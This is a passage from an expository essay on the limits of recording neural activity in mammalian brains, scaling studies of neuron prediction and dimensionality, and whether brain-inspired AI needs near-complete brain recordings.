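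These estimates are higher than the informal ones, but they are rough. Kaszás and colleagues multiplied the volume each device pushes through by the average density of neurons, which assumes that the device kills every neuron in its path and none beside it. For Neuropixels in animals, they estimated 927 neurons destroyed and 200 recorded, a butcher number of about 4.6. If the same probe had recorded 370 neurons, the number would have been 2.5. More electrodes or better spike sorting can therefore lower the butcher number without reducing the damage.

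Flexible threads still damage brain tissue during insertion. They are soft enough to stay in the brain for months with little scarring, but too soft to enter it on their own, so researchers attach each thread to a stiff rod, push both in and then pull the rod out. In the most promising experiment that Kaszás and colleagues found, 64 threads with 1,024 electrodes recorded 987 neurons in one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The threads were 1 micrometre thick and 25 micrometres wide, but the rods were 25 micrometres across. Insertion destroyed at least 4% of the tissue, while the recording captured about 1% of the neurons, or 5 to 10% of the active ones if most neurons there were nearly silent.

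Some researchers inject a flexible mesh through a needle instead. The mesh itself does little damage, but the needle can leave a wound hundreds of micrometres wide, and the butcher number (the number of neurons killed or damaged per neuron recorded) can exceed 1,000. These wounds heal within a few months, but healing does not restore the original circuit, and recording the whole brain would require wounds throughout it.

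### Reaching deeper with light

Microscopes can film deeper by correcting for scattering. Tissue scatters light in a complicated way that stays fixed over very short periods, so a microscope can measure the scattering and shape its laser beam to cancel it. But living tissue keeps moving, so the microscope may have to repeat the measurement faster than it takes each picture. Researchers can also reach deep neurons by implanting lenses or optical fibres, though these displace tissue, as electrodes do.

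By the end of 2025, microscopes could film through the full depth of a mouse's visual cortex but still could not reach most of the brain. *Multiregion neuronal activity* suggests building several identical optical systems side by side, each filming about a million neurons, to cover most of the mouse cortex. This could increase the number of neurons recorded severalfold without new physics. The instrument would still take only about two samples per second, and its lasers would deliver several times as much heat.

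### Ultrasound

Ultrasound passes through soft tissue much more easily than light does, but its resolution depends on its frequency. To distinguish details of 15 micrometres, about the size of a neuron, it needs a frequency of around 100 megahertz. At that frequency, according to Marblestone and colleagues, each centimetre of brain tissue weakens the signal 100,000-fold, and bone weakens it even more.

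At lower frequencies, ultrasound can track changes in blood flow at a resolution of about 100 micrometres, which makes it similar to functional magnetic resonance imaging but sharper. Researchers have used this method to predict which movement a monkey was planning. But it is poorly suited to recording single neurons, because a cube 100 micrometres wide contains about 90 neurons in the mouse cortex, and blood flow responds far too slowly to show spikes.

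Ultrasound might be more useful for communicating with implanted sensors. At 10 megahertz, its wavelength in tissue is only 150 micrometres, so many transmitters could fit into a mouse brain and work independently. It loses about two-thirds of its power per centimetre, a tolerable loss. In 2016 researchers used ultrasound to communicate with a sensor about 3 millimetres long that recorded from a nerve in a rat's leg. Sensors placed throughout the brain would have to be hundreds of times smaller in each dimension, and their electronics would still have to meet the heat limit.

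### Probes in blood vessels

Blood vessels already reach every part of the brain, so a probe that travelled through them would not have to cut through tissue. The company Synchron has implanted stents, small mesh tubes with 16 electrodes each, in about ten patients. The stent sits in a large vein next to the motor cortex and records the combined activity of many neurons, which patients can use to control a computer. In 2023 another team threaded flexible probes into vessels less than 100 micrometres wide in rats and detected spikes from single neurons through the vessel walls.

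Recording every neuron this way would require going into the capillaries, the smallest vessels. Marblestone and colleagues cite an average distance of 73 micrometres between capillaries. If each electrode recorded 100 neurons, the electrodes would have to be about 80 micrometres apart, so nearly every capillary would need a wire. Some capillaries are only 3 to 4 micrometres wide, and red blood cells already have to squeeze through them. Blocking a large fraction of them could cause a stroke or kill the surrounding tissue. The method therefore reduces the damage from a few probes but might not reduce it in a complete recording.

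### Recording activity in molecules

Molecular recording, in which each neuron writes its own activity into a molecule, would avoid the limits on wires, light and heat most completely. One example is Kording's proposal to use a DNA-copying enzyme. The neurons would make the recording equipment themselves, so they could all record at once. Researchers would read the results after the animal's death.

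The hardest part is determining when each spike occurred. Enzymes that copy DNA move along it at slightly irregular speeds, so copies that start together drift out of step. Averaging over many copies helps, but Marblestone and colleagues found that even 10,000 copies per cell would keep timing accurate to within 10 milliseconds for at most a few seconds. They suggested using flashes of light to pause the enzymes and bring them back into step. Recordings with less precise timing would be much easier to make.

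The recording would also use some of the cell's resources. If 10,000 copies each grew by 1,000 DNA letters per second, a neuron would make as much DNA as a human genome every five minutes. It could probably store that much for minutes or hours, but would have to fold the DNA tightly.

By 2023, researchers had built a protein version that works in living mouse brains. Cells add new pieces to a growing protein chain, and coloured tags show which pieces were added when certain genes were active. These genes respond to neural activity over minutes to hours, so the chains can show roughly when a neuron was active but not single spikes. Capturing every spike would require timing at least 10,000 times more precise.

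Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings to cover only a limited share of larger brains "for the foreseeable future", even as complete wiring maps of dead tissue become feasible. They recommend first aiming for comprehensive recordings in worms, zebrafish larvae and flies. For mammals, they recommend developing ways to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules when researchers cannot record them all.

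## Experiments on what more neurons add

If researchers can record only a sample of the neurons in a mammalian brain, it matters how much the rest would add. One way to find out is to train a model on some of the recorded neurons, test how well it predicts the activity of others, and repeat the test with larger recordings. Prediction accuracy is measurable, though it is not the same as understanding. In most of these tests, accuracy keeps rising with more data, but each further gain takes a much larger increase in data than the last.

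### Predicting a neuron from its neighbours

Stevenson and Kording ran an early version of this test in the paper that reported the seven-year doubling time. They compared two kinds of model using recordings from the motor cortex, which controls movement, and the visual cortex.

The first kind of model describes a neuron's firing rate as a function of something outside the brain, such as the direction of an arm movement or the angle of a striped pattern. Researchers fit the model to one neuron at a time, so it predicts that neuron equally well whether they recorded ten others or ten thousand.

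The second kind includes interactions between neurons. A typical version has this form:

expected spikes of neuron *i* = exp(*b*ᵢ + effect of stimulus or movement + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ × recent spikes of neuron *j*)

Here *b*ᵢ sets the neuron's baseline rate, and the weight *w*ᵢⱼ is positive if neuron *i* tends to fire after neuron *j* fires and negative if it tends to fall silent after neuron *j* fires. According to Musacchio, the accuracy of these models rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, in both motor and visual cortex. Going from 10 neurons to 100 therefore helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

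Stevenson and Kording did not expect this to continue until every neuron was recorded. A cortical neuron receives input from thousands of others, and their recordings contained few of those. Most recorded neurons were probably useful only as indirect evidence, because they shared some inputs with the neuron being predicted. Each additional neuron adds some evidence of this kind, but much of it overlaps with what the others provide. Once a recording includes most of the inputs that matter, further neurons should add almost nothing. The number of neurons at which the gains level off depends on how strongly the neurons are correlated and how they are spread through the tissue, and recordings that miss nearly all the inputs cannot show what that number is.

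### Digital twins of the visual cortex

Digital twins allow larger tests. Many have a core, shared by all the neurons, that turns video into visual features, and a readout for each neuron that combines those features to predict its response. Mineault and colleagues consider separately how cores and readouts scale. Recordings from other animals can improve the core, while a neuron's readout mostly improves when researchers record that neuron for longer. In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published a twin of this type, trained on several mice, that could also predict responses to new types of stimulus.

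The largest scaling study so far, *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, April 2026), pooled calcium imaging of 2.3 million neurons from 323 sessions in 73 mice. The mice ran on a wheel with their heads fixed while they watched films, photographs and artificial patterns. The total is more than twice the million neurons in the largest single recording, but an average session covered only about 7,000. The data contain 150 billion samples, or about 65,000 per neuron. At the microscopes' rates of 6 to 14 samples per second, that is roughly 1.5 to 3 hours per session and 400 to 1,000 hours in all.

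Willeke and colleagues trained models on 8, 16, 32, 64 or all 323 sessions, then tested each one on held-out data from the same seven mice. Each model predicted one second of activity in 3,072 neurons, given different kinds of information. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The table gives results for a model with about 5 million parameters in its main layers. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in sessions, which is the total gain divided by 1.6, because going from 8 sessions to 323 is a 40-fold increase and log₁₀(40) is about 1.6.

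| What the model predicts, and from what | 8 sessions | 323 sessions | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, from the previous second of activity | 0.18 | 0.22 | about 0.025 |
| Neurons, from the previous second and the video | 0.25 | 0.32 | about 0.04 |
| Neurons, from 256 others recorded at the same time | 0.25 | 0.28 | about 0.02 |
| Neurons, from 256 others and the video | 0.27 | 0.35 | about 0.05 |
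| Running and eye measurements, from neurons | 0.59 | 0.69 | about 0.06 |

The scores look low partly because neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing. Willeke and colleagues did not correct for this, so even a perfect model of how the neurons respond to video would score below 1. Still, a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the signal.

If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the data, each tenfold increase in data adds the amount in the last column. Raising the first score from 0.22 to 0.32 would then take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much data. Doubling the data would add less than 0.01. These figures are rough because they come from a line drawn between two rounded scores.

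If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of neurons, exponential growth in recording would raise accuracy only linearly over time. A tenfold increase in neurons takes 3.3 doublings, which is about 17 years at the 5.2-year doubling time for electrodes and about five years at the 1.6-year doubling time for imaging. Pooled datasets can grow faster, because a laboratory can add sessions and mice without recording more neurons at once.

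Better models helped as much as more data did. On the same eight sessions, an earlier model scored 0.12 at forecasting from past activity alone and OmniMouse scored 0.18, a gain of 0.06. Training OmniMouse on 40 times as many sessions added another 0.04. With the video included, the better model and the extra sessions each added 0.07. Making the model bigger stopped helping at around 80 million parameters in the main layers. Willeke and colleagues conclude that data now limits these models. That is fair as far as model size is concerned, but a better design could still get more out of existing recordings.

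They also suggest that much larger and richer datasets might produce sudden new abilities, as they say happened with large language models. This is an analogy, and their curves show no sign of such a jump. They note that about 60,000 neurons from eight mice were enough for a strong model, probably because many neurons carry overlapping information, and that the further gains look modest.

Other groups have found different limits. According to Willeke and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (2025) doubted that the scaling laws of machine learning apply to recordings of single neurons, because differences between sessions affected the result so much. Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in electrode recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys and people. But Antonello and colleagues (2023) saw no levelling off when predicting brain scans of people listening to language. Each of those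 scans averages over many neurons, which may make it easier to predict.

### Data from more animals and neurons recorded together

These experiments are weaker evidence about recording a whole brain than their size suggests. Willeke and colleagues mostly added sessions from other mice, while the neurons available in each test stayed the same. The extra data helped the model learn what visual cortex is generally like, but did not include more of the inputs to any particular neuron, as a fuller recording of one brain would.

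Part of the study comes closer to that question. When Willeke and colleagues gave the model the activity of more neurons recorded at the same time as the ones it had to predict, its accuracy rose smoothly. They used at most about a thousand, a tiny fraction of the inputs and neighbours that could influence 3,072 neurons, so Stevenson and Kording's prediction that accuracy will level off in a nearly complete recording remains untested in mammals. Accuracy could also rise faster than logarithmically for a while if a recording began to include many neurons that directly drive one another.

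Zebrafish larvae are an obvious choice for these experiments because researchers can film most of a larva's brain. Lueckmann and colleagues built ZAPBench, the dataset of more than 70,000 neurons filmed for two hours, to test how well models can forecast activity across a whole brain. Their first models did better than simple baselines, such as repeating past activity, but left much room for improvement. Because ZAPBench comes from a single fish, it is better suited to comparing models than to measuring the benefit of more data. Researchers could use it to test the effect of more neurons by hiding part of the brain from a model and revealing it in stages. However, the recording has only one sample per second, so it captures only the slow results of interactions that take milliseconds.

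Recording for longer may matter as much as recording more neurons. Duan and colleagues (2025), cited by Willeke and colleagues, found that longer recordings improved prediction, using calcium imaging of fewer than 90,000 neurons, mostly from zebrafish.

Adding neurons also makes the model larger. OmniMouse learns about 340 parameters to identify each neuron, or 779 million in total, far more than the rest of the model uses. At that rate, a twin of all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would need about 24 billion parameters just to tell the neurons apart. Large language models are already bigger than that, but each of the twin's identifying parameters would have to be learned from the activity of a single neuron.

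### Measuring the number of patterns

Researchers also disagree about how much they could learn from a complete recording. If the activity of 10,000 neurons mostly follows 20 shared patterns, a sample of a few hundred neurons might reveal all 20. If the number of patterns keeps growing with the number of neurons, a sample will always miss some.

The number of independent patterns is called the dimensionality of the activity. To measure it, researchers usually calculate the covariance of every pair of neurons, meaning how much the two vary together. A method called principal component analysis then finds the pattern that accounts for the most variance, the pattern that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. If the variances of these patterns are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, a common summary is the participation ratio:

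*D* = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

*D* is 1 if all the variance lies in one pattern, and *N* if *N* patterns share it equally. The measure can hide differences in how the variance is distributed, since variances of 7, 7 and 1 give the same *D* as variances of 9, 3 and 3, about 2.3.

Several experiments have found that neural activity varies along few dimensions. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* (2016) reports that tens of neurons were enough to identify the main patterns of shared activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. According to Musacchio, a 2025 study by Komi and colleagues found that three patterns explained more than 80% of the variance in firing rates in the spinal circuits that control walking.

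The simplicity of the tasks may be part of the reason. Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* (2017) describes a theory by Surya Ganguli and collaborators in which the complexity of the task helps to determine how many neurons researchers need to record. They checked it against 109 neurons that another laboratory had recorded while a monkey reached for a single target 147 times. Subsets of the neurons gave much the same result as the full set. A monkey repeating one movement is unlikely to produce hundreds of patterns of neural activity, so this result is weak evidence of how many neurons researchers would need to study an animal's everyday behavior.

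Small recordings can also mislead in the other direction. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) found that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of rats rose linearly with the number of neurons, and rose faster between trials than while the rats were responding to a stimulus. A newer study shows that linear growth in a small recording does not mean the growth will continue.

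Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, worked out how the participation ratio should change with the number of neurons *N*:

*D* = *N* / (1 + *v*² + (*N* − 1)(*m*² + *s*²))

The quantity *v* measures how unevenly activity is distributed among neurons. The average covariance between pairs is *m*, and *s* is how widely those covariances vary, both relative to the average variance of a single neuron. When *N* is small, the last term hardly matters and *D* grows almost in proportion to *N*. When *N* is large, *D* approaches a ceiling of 1/(*m*² + *s*²). For example, if *v*² is 1 and *m*² + *s*² is 0.005, then 100 neurons give a dimensionality of 40, 1,000 give 143 and 10,000 give 192, and the ceiling is 200. Even very weak correlations impose a ceiling, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the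 number of neurons.

Dahmen and colleagues applied the formula to 26 recordings from the visual cortex of mice, each made with six Neuropixels probes and covering 125 to 520 neurons. The mice were free to run on a treadmill in front of a blank grey screen. The formula predicted that dimensionality would level off by a few thousand neurons, at a value of at least several hundred. To check the method, they used calcium recordings of more than 10,000 neurons in another part of the cortex. A prediction made from only 275 of those neurons agreed well with the full data. This supports using small samples to estimate the participation ratio of local cortex, at least while a mouse is doing very little.

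### The million-neuron result

Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, reached the opposite conclusion. They imaged a million neurons across the mouse cortex with light beads microscopy and found that dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons, up to the largest number they recorded. About half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. The rest was spread over the growing number of other dimensions, which had no immediate link to behaviour and each involved fine-grained activity across the cortex. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggests in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier estimates may have been too low because researchers could not record enough neurons.

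Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams count dimensions. Manley and colleagues used shared variance component analysis, which splits the neurons into two sets and looks for patterns that appear in both. It then checks whether each pattern still links the sets at time points not used to find it. Every pattern that passes counts as one dimension, however little variance it explains. The participation ratio instead gives weak patterns almost no weight.

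A simple example shows that both results can be true of the same brain. Suppose 16 equally strong patterns account for half the variance, and *K* weak patterns share the other half equally. The participation ratio is then:

*D* = 1 / (1/64 + 1/(4*K*))

The participation ratio, *D*, rises only from 63 to 64 when the number of weak patterns increases from 1,000 to 100,000. Dahmen and colleagues acknowledge that measures like the one Manley and colleagues used may not level off as theirs does.

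How dimensionality grows also depends on which neurons are added. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues filmed the brains of six zebrafish larvae, five of them hunting, ten times per second. They divided each brain into about 2,000 regions, which probably contained several neurons each. When they added regions at random from the whole brain, the participation ratio levelled off. When they started with a group that behaved alike and gradually widened it, the ratio kept rising, because each addition behaved differently from the regions already included. Choosing regions by location gave results in between. Widening a microscope's view of the cortex could therefore produce what looks like unlimited growth. The zebrafish data are limited evidence about single neurons, but the researchers found similar patterns in mouse recordings made with electrodes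 and two-photon microscopes.

It is still unclear whether the weak patterns matter. Manley and colleagues think they could reflect internal and possibly cognitive processes, in which case a small sample would miss much of what is interesting about a brain. According to an abstract for a talk on the same work, on the seminar site World Wide, these patterns have no immediate link to the senses either. But a pattern can be reliable without the brain using it. The mice had their heads fixed and had no task, so there was little behaviour for a pattern to correlate with. A better test would be to record a million neurons while mice solved a difficult problem, and check whether the weak patterns predicted their choices.

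### Why passive recording may not be enough

A model can predict activity accurately and still be wrong about what causes it. Suppose neuron A often fires just before neuron C. A may be driving C, or a third neuron may be driving both. If a third neuron is driving both and the recording misses it, a model will wrongly give A a strong influence on C. A recording of every neuron would include the third one, which is one of the best arguments for recording whole brains.

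But even a complete recording may not show how much each neuron influences another. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and C fires after them. A model can attribute C's activity entirely to A, entirely to B, or half to each, and its predictions will be identical. In a simple model where C's activity equals *w*A × A + *w*B × B, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Recording for longer does not help if A and B keep firing together.

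The same problem occurs on a larger scale whenever activity has few dimensions. Suppose the activity of 10,000 neurons is always a combination of 200 patterns. A linear model has 10,000 weights for the inputs to each neuron, but the recording can determine only 200 combinations of those weights. Real activity is less restricted, and the many weak patterns that Manley and colleagues found would help determine more combinations. But because these patterns are weak, separating their effects from noise takes a lot of data.

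The length of the recording sets another limit. If any of a mouse's 70 million neurons could influence any other, a linear model would have 70 million unknown weights for each neuron and would need at least that many samples to determine them. At 200 samples per second, that takes 97 hours, even with no noise and no neurons that fire together. At the two samples per second of the million-neuron recording, it takes more than a year. A connectome would shorten this by showing which neurons are connected. If each neuron had 10,000 possible inputs instead of 70 million, 50 seconds of recording at 200 samples per second would be enough. That estimate is too optimistic for real, noisy neurons, and it ignores the chemical signals that bypass synapses, but it shows why a wiring map could improve a model more than further recording.

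Researchers can separate the effects of neurons that fire together by perturbing them, which means changing their activity and observing the result. The usual method is optogenetics, in which neurons carry a light-sensitive protein that lets a flash of light switch them on or off. If neurons A and B always fire together, stimulating A alone shows how much of neuron C's response comes from A. Randi and colleagues used this approach to trace signals in the worm.

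A similar open question in the dimensionality research is whether inhibitory neurons, which suppress the firing of others, reduce the number of dimensions in neural activity. Dahmen and colleagues found that activity in the visual cortex tended to have fewer dimensions when these neurons were more active. Their theory predicts this, but the recordings alone cannot show that inhibition caused the change, since something else could have affected both. They suggest using optogenetics to test how particular types of neuron shape the activity.

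Perturbing every neuron in a mouse's brain would be as hard as recording every one. Stimulating 70 million neurons in turn, for one second each, would take more than two years, about as long as a laboratory mouse lives. Researchers would have to stimulate groups of neurons instead, or choose the experiments that best distinguish between competing models. Musacchio mentions a version of the Neuropixels probe, under development in 2025, that can stimulate neurons with light while recording them.

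## Whether brain-inspired AI has to wait for full recordings

If brains hold lessons for AI, and researchers cannot record whole mammalian brains soon, AI built on those lessons might seem to be a long way off too. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI lacks some ingredient that it needs to match people at most cognitive work.
2. Brains have that ingredient.
3. Only a near-complete recording of a brain's activity would reveal it.
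4. Such recordings are decades away.

The limits on wires, light and heat are good reasons to accept the last premise for mammals. The other three are more doubtful, and the argument fails if any of them is false. Mineault and colleagues, for example, reject the third because they expect samples of neurons to be useful for AI safety.

### What AI lacks

*From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, a 2020 paper, uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that AI is missing an ingredient. According to the theorem, no learning algorithm is efficient at every possible problem, so an algorithm learns quickly only if its built-in assumptions suit the problem. People need far fewer examples than AI does, so their brains presumably contain good assumptions about the world. The paper concludes that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI as versatile as a person, requires learning the principles behind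 the brain's efficiency.

The theorem supports only part of that conclusion. It implies that AI needs suitable assumptions, but engineers might find them without studying brains, or make up for weak ones with more data. Another criticism in the 2020 paper was that every new task needed its own labelled examples or a huge amount of trial and error, but large language models have since learned many tasks from one body of text.

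The best-known statement of the case for neuroscience is *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022). Its 27 authors include Kording, Marblestone and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour cannot be told apart from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. In the published version, Zador and colleagues (2023) note that AI could beat anyone at chess but could not reliably fetch the set from a shelf and lay out the pieces. They consider it quite likely that AI needs new inspiration from natural intelligence, and argue that once AI matches the perception and movement of animals, the remaining step to human intelligence will be much smaller.

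Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) updated the list in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, after a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers. They name three gaps: AI cannot interact well with the physical world, it does not keep learning after training, and it uses too much energy and data. They regard longer context windows and access to outside documents as workarounds, because neither changes what the model has learned. But they grant that scaling current methods may continue to bring gains, and they do not predict whether progress will stall in three years or fifteen.

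Past claims about what AI lacks have often been wrong. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Zador said he had been convinced that no language model would be any good without grounding, meaning experience that ties words to the physical world. He used to test models by asking what was wrong with making shoelaces from uncooked spaghetti. GPT-3.5 failed, but GPT-4 explained the problem at length, and Zador conceded that he had been wrong. His mistake suggests caution about concluding from a current failure that AI is missing some ingredient. The gaps listed in 2026 may not close in the same way, though, especially since handling objects is different from describing them.

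AI uses far more energy than the brain, but this may not prevent it from matching people. Zador and colleagues put the energy used to train GPT-3 at over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, would take some 5,700 years to use that much. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, replies that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much per hour as his local minimum wage. That would be 200 kilowatts, or $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Greater efficiency would make AI cheaper and more widely available, but people could build and use human-level AI without it.

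### Whether brains have the ingredient

Brains show that general intelligence is possible. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) calls the brain the only universally agreed example of intelligence, though not necessarily its upper limit. If people can do something that AI cannot, whatever makes it possible exists somewhere in people, but it may not be in the spikes of an adult brain, where a recording could capture it.

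Some of an animal's skill may come from its body. In 2026 Zador and colleagues pointed out that tendons store and release energy as an animal moves, which leaves the nervous system with less to control. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre. A robot with a stiff hand and few sensors might stay clumsy even with a perfect copy of the brain's control algorithm. Animals are also born with many of their skills and learn others in a set order. A recording of an adult would capture the results of evolution and childhood without showing how they produced those skills.

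Zador and colleagues defend brain-inspired AI against critics, who often say that engineers do not study birds to build better planes. They reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds. More fundamentally, they argue, aircraft designers are not trying to match everything a bird can do, whereas many AI researchers are trying to match everything a person can do. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to watch how birds do it.

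That is a good reason to study brains, but it does not show that AI has to copy them. Byrnes suggests that evolution used slow, parallel, spiking neurons because it had nothing else, and that the same computation might run better on fast serial processors. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), Ankit Patel, a neuroscientist and engineer, said that the specific circuit patterns found in brains rarely appear in AI, probably because AI has not faced the same evolutionary and physical constraints.

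### From single neurons to convolutional networks

AI's past borrowings from neuroscience are the best available test of whether it needs near-complete recordings. The clearest example began in the late 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used microelectrodes to record neurons in the visual cortex of cats, one at a time. *Wider Than the Sky* recounts that they discovered, partly by luck, that each cell responded best to lines at a particular angle. Cells that responded to similar angles lay close together.

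By 1962 Hubel and Wiesel had distinguished two main types of cell. A simple cell responded to a line at one angle in one place, while a complex cell responded to a line at that angle anywhere within a small area. They proposed that each complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places. In later work on monkeys, they extended this idea, proposing that signals enter the middle layers of the cortex and pass to cells with more complicated preferences. According to *The life of the cortical column*, they could imagine several layouts for the groups of cells, including a checkerboard and parallel slabs. To choose between them, they stained the tissue to reveal the ends of nerve fibres, so even this early work combined recordings of activity with maps of structure.

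In 1980 the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima used the two cell types in an artificial network, the neocognitron. LeCun and others later developed convolutional networks, which learn their own features from examples. The basic operation is:

output at (*i*, *j*) = Σ *w*(*a*, *b*) × pixel at (*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*)

The weights *w* form a small filter that detects one feature, such as a vertical edge, and the network applies the same filter at every position. The repeated filter acts like a group of simple cells that share a preferred angle but respond to different places. A second step, called pooling, combines the outputs from neighbouring positions, much as a complex cell does. Sharing the filter greatly reduces the number of weights. Connecting every pixel of a 100 by 100 pixel image to 10,000 separate detectors would take 100 million weights, whereas one shared filter of 5 by 5 pixels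 has 25.

This idea took a long time to pay off, but the delay had little to do with a shortage of recorded neurons. Fukushima's network came 18 years after the 1962 paper, and convolutional networks became dominant in image recognition only in the 2010s. Aimone (2017), in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, attributes their success mainly to large sets of labelled images and to graphics processors that could train big networks. Zador and colleagues suggest the gap may have arisen because few people were trained in both neuroscience and AI.

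### Dopamine and the algorithm that came first

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the algorithm came before the decisive recordings. Psychologists had studied how animals learn from reward since Edward Thorndike's experiments in the 1890s. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal difference learning, in which a program predicts how much reward lies ahead and keeps correcting its prediction. The correction depends on an error, δ:

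δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V* is the reward predicted from a given moment on, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and that γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Before any learning, *V* is 0 throughout, so the error is 1 when the juice arrives. After learning, *V* rises from 0 to 1 when the light unexpectedly comes on, so the error is 1 then and 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1.

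Wolfram Schultz found the same pattern when he recorded single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived, and after training they fired at the signal that predicted it. When the juice did not come, they briefly fell silent. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how this pattern matched temporal difference learning.

Accounts differ on which field inspired the other. In 2023 Zador and colleagues cited the 1997 paper among the findings that inspired reinforcement learning, although the algorithm was older than the paper. In 2026 they wrote that Sutton and Barto had formalised the signal independently. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* describes an exchange in which psychology and neuroscience laid the foundations for the algorithms, and the algorithms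 then transformed the understanding of dopamine. The behavioural experiments that started this exchange required no neural recordings.

Hubel, Wiesel and Schultz succeeded by recording one neuron at a time because what they were looking for repeats across many neurons. Dopamine neurons broadcast a similar error signal, so recording a few is enough to learn what the rest are doing. Simple cells do the same job for different angles and places. They would have missed anything that existed only in the joint activity of thousands of neurons, however long they recorded. Their discoveries show that some useful ideas can be found by recording very few neurons, but not that all the remaining ones can, because until recently researchers had only small recordings to learn from.

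Small recordings may have missed a useful idea in the hippocampus. Aimone says neuroscientists have studied it about as thoroughly as the visual cortex, yet it has had very little influence on computing. An early theory treated memories as stable patterns that the network could complete from a fragment, but he says it inspired no new computing ability for about forty years. He thinks a more useful theory may describe how the activity of the whole population changes over time, which would require recording many neurons together. *Integrating Model Development*, however, credits the hippocampus with inspiring artificial networks that have an external memory, such as the Neural Turing Machine. Even if Aimone is right, tracking those changes in activity might take hundreds or thousands of neurons, far fewer than a full recording would include.

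### What transformers owe to the brain

The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, owes little to recordings of any size. Its central operation is called attention. For each word (or part of a word), the network computes a query, and compares it with a key computed for each word in the text it can see. The better the match, the more weight that word's information gets. In the standard notation:

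attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

*Q* and *K* hold the queries and keys, *V* holds the information to be combined, and *d* is the number of entries in each query. The softmax function turns the matching scores into weights that add up to 1. Nothing in the formula comes from a measurement of neurons.

Zador told Middlebrooks that transformers are "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI", because they look very little like anything he expects to find in a brain. He attributed their success to how well they suit current graphics processors. But the 2023 article he led describes attention in networks as loosely inspired by attention in the brain, and the 2026 paper he led traces it to the principle that the cortex devotes its resources to relevant inputs. That principle is general enough for an engineer to use without any neural data.

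Most of the researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 worked at Google, which contradicts the 2026 paper's further claim that the major architectures, including transformers, originated in academic research and that industry merely scaled them up. So at least one major advance came from an AI company, and it drew at most loosely on the brain. This weakens the case that the next advance must come from neuroscience.

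*Brain-AI convergence*, published in June 2026, identifies features that transformers share with the neocortex, such as hierarchical attention, and suggests that aligning AI more closely with the brain on these points could make it more efficient. These similarities do not prove that transformers were modeled on the brain. If engineers reached the same solutions independently, that is evidence that they can find what brains use without recording it, and it may also mean that brains are a good place to look for refinements.

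### Disagreement over neuroscience's shrinking role

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to the 2022 preprint in an online discussion. He agreed that AGI might not be a simple extension of current systems, but saw no sign that this was becoming more likely. He argued that scaling up simple systems had worked better than almost all sceptics expected, while insights from neuroscience had steadily become less important. He also thought that examples of what models could not do were becoming increasingly strained.

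Christiano cited a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, in which about 17% thought that scaling could solve practically any important problem in their field. He guessed that the figure would have been below 5% before 2018. About 60% still expected a result from linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the field's top five advances by 2030, a share he took to be a record low. These figures support his view only weakly, since he had no earlier survey to compare them with and the question about linguistics and cognitive science did not mention neuroscience. Most respondents also doubted that scaling alone would be enough.

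One reply was that the 27 authors included senior figures at leading AI laboratories, who could steer research towards the brain. Christiano answered that 27 people holding a view does not show that it is spreading. Zador and colleagues agree with him about the trend, writing that exchange between neuroscience and AI has become far less common and that AI often draws on decades-old neuroscience findings. They call this a missed opportunity, whereas Christiano treats it as evidence about where progress is likely to come from.

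Another reply was that past trends are a poor guide to what better instruments could reveal. A commenter suggested that fMRI could become a hundred times sharper within ten years if governments paid for it, and might then capture activity throughout the human brain. This is a poor example, because fMRI is too slow to show spikes, however sharp it gets. Christiano did not expect much from fMRI either, but he accepted that more detailed measurements over the coming decades could yield different, more useful insights, while maintaining that the current trend still matters. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since better recordings can reverse the trend only if they arrive while AI can still benefit from them.

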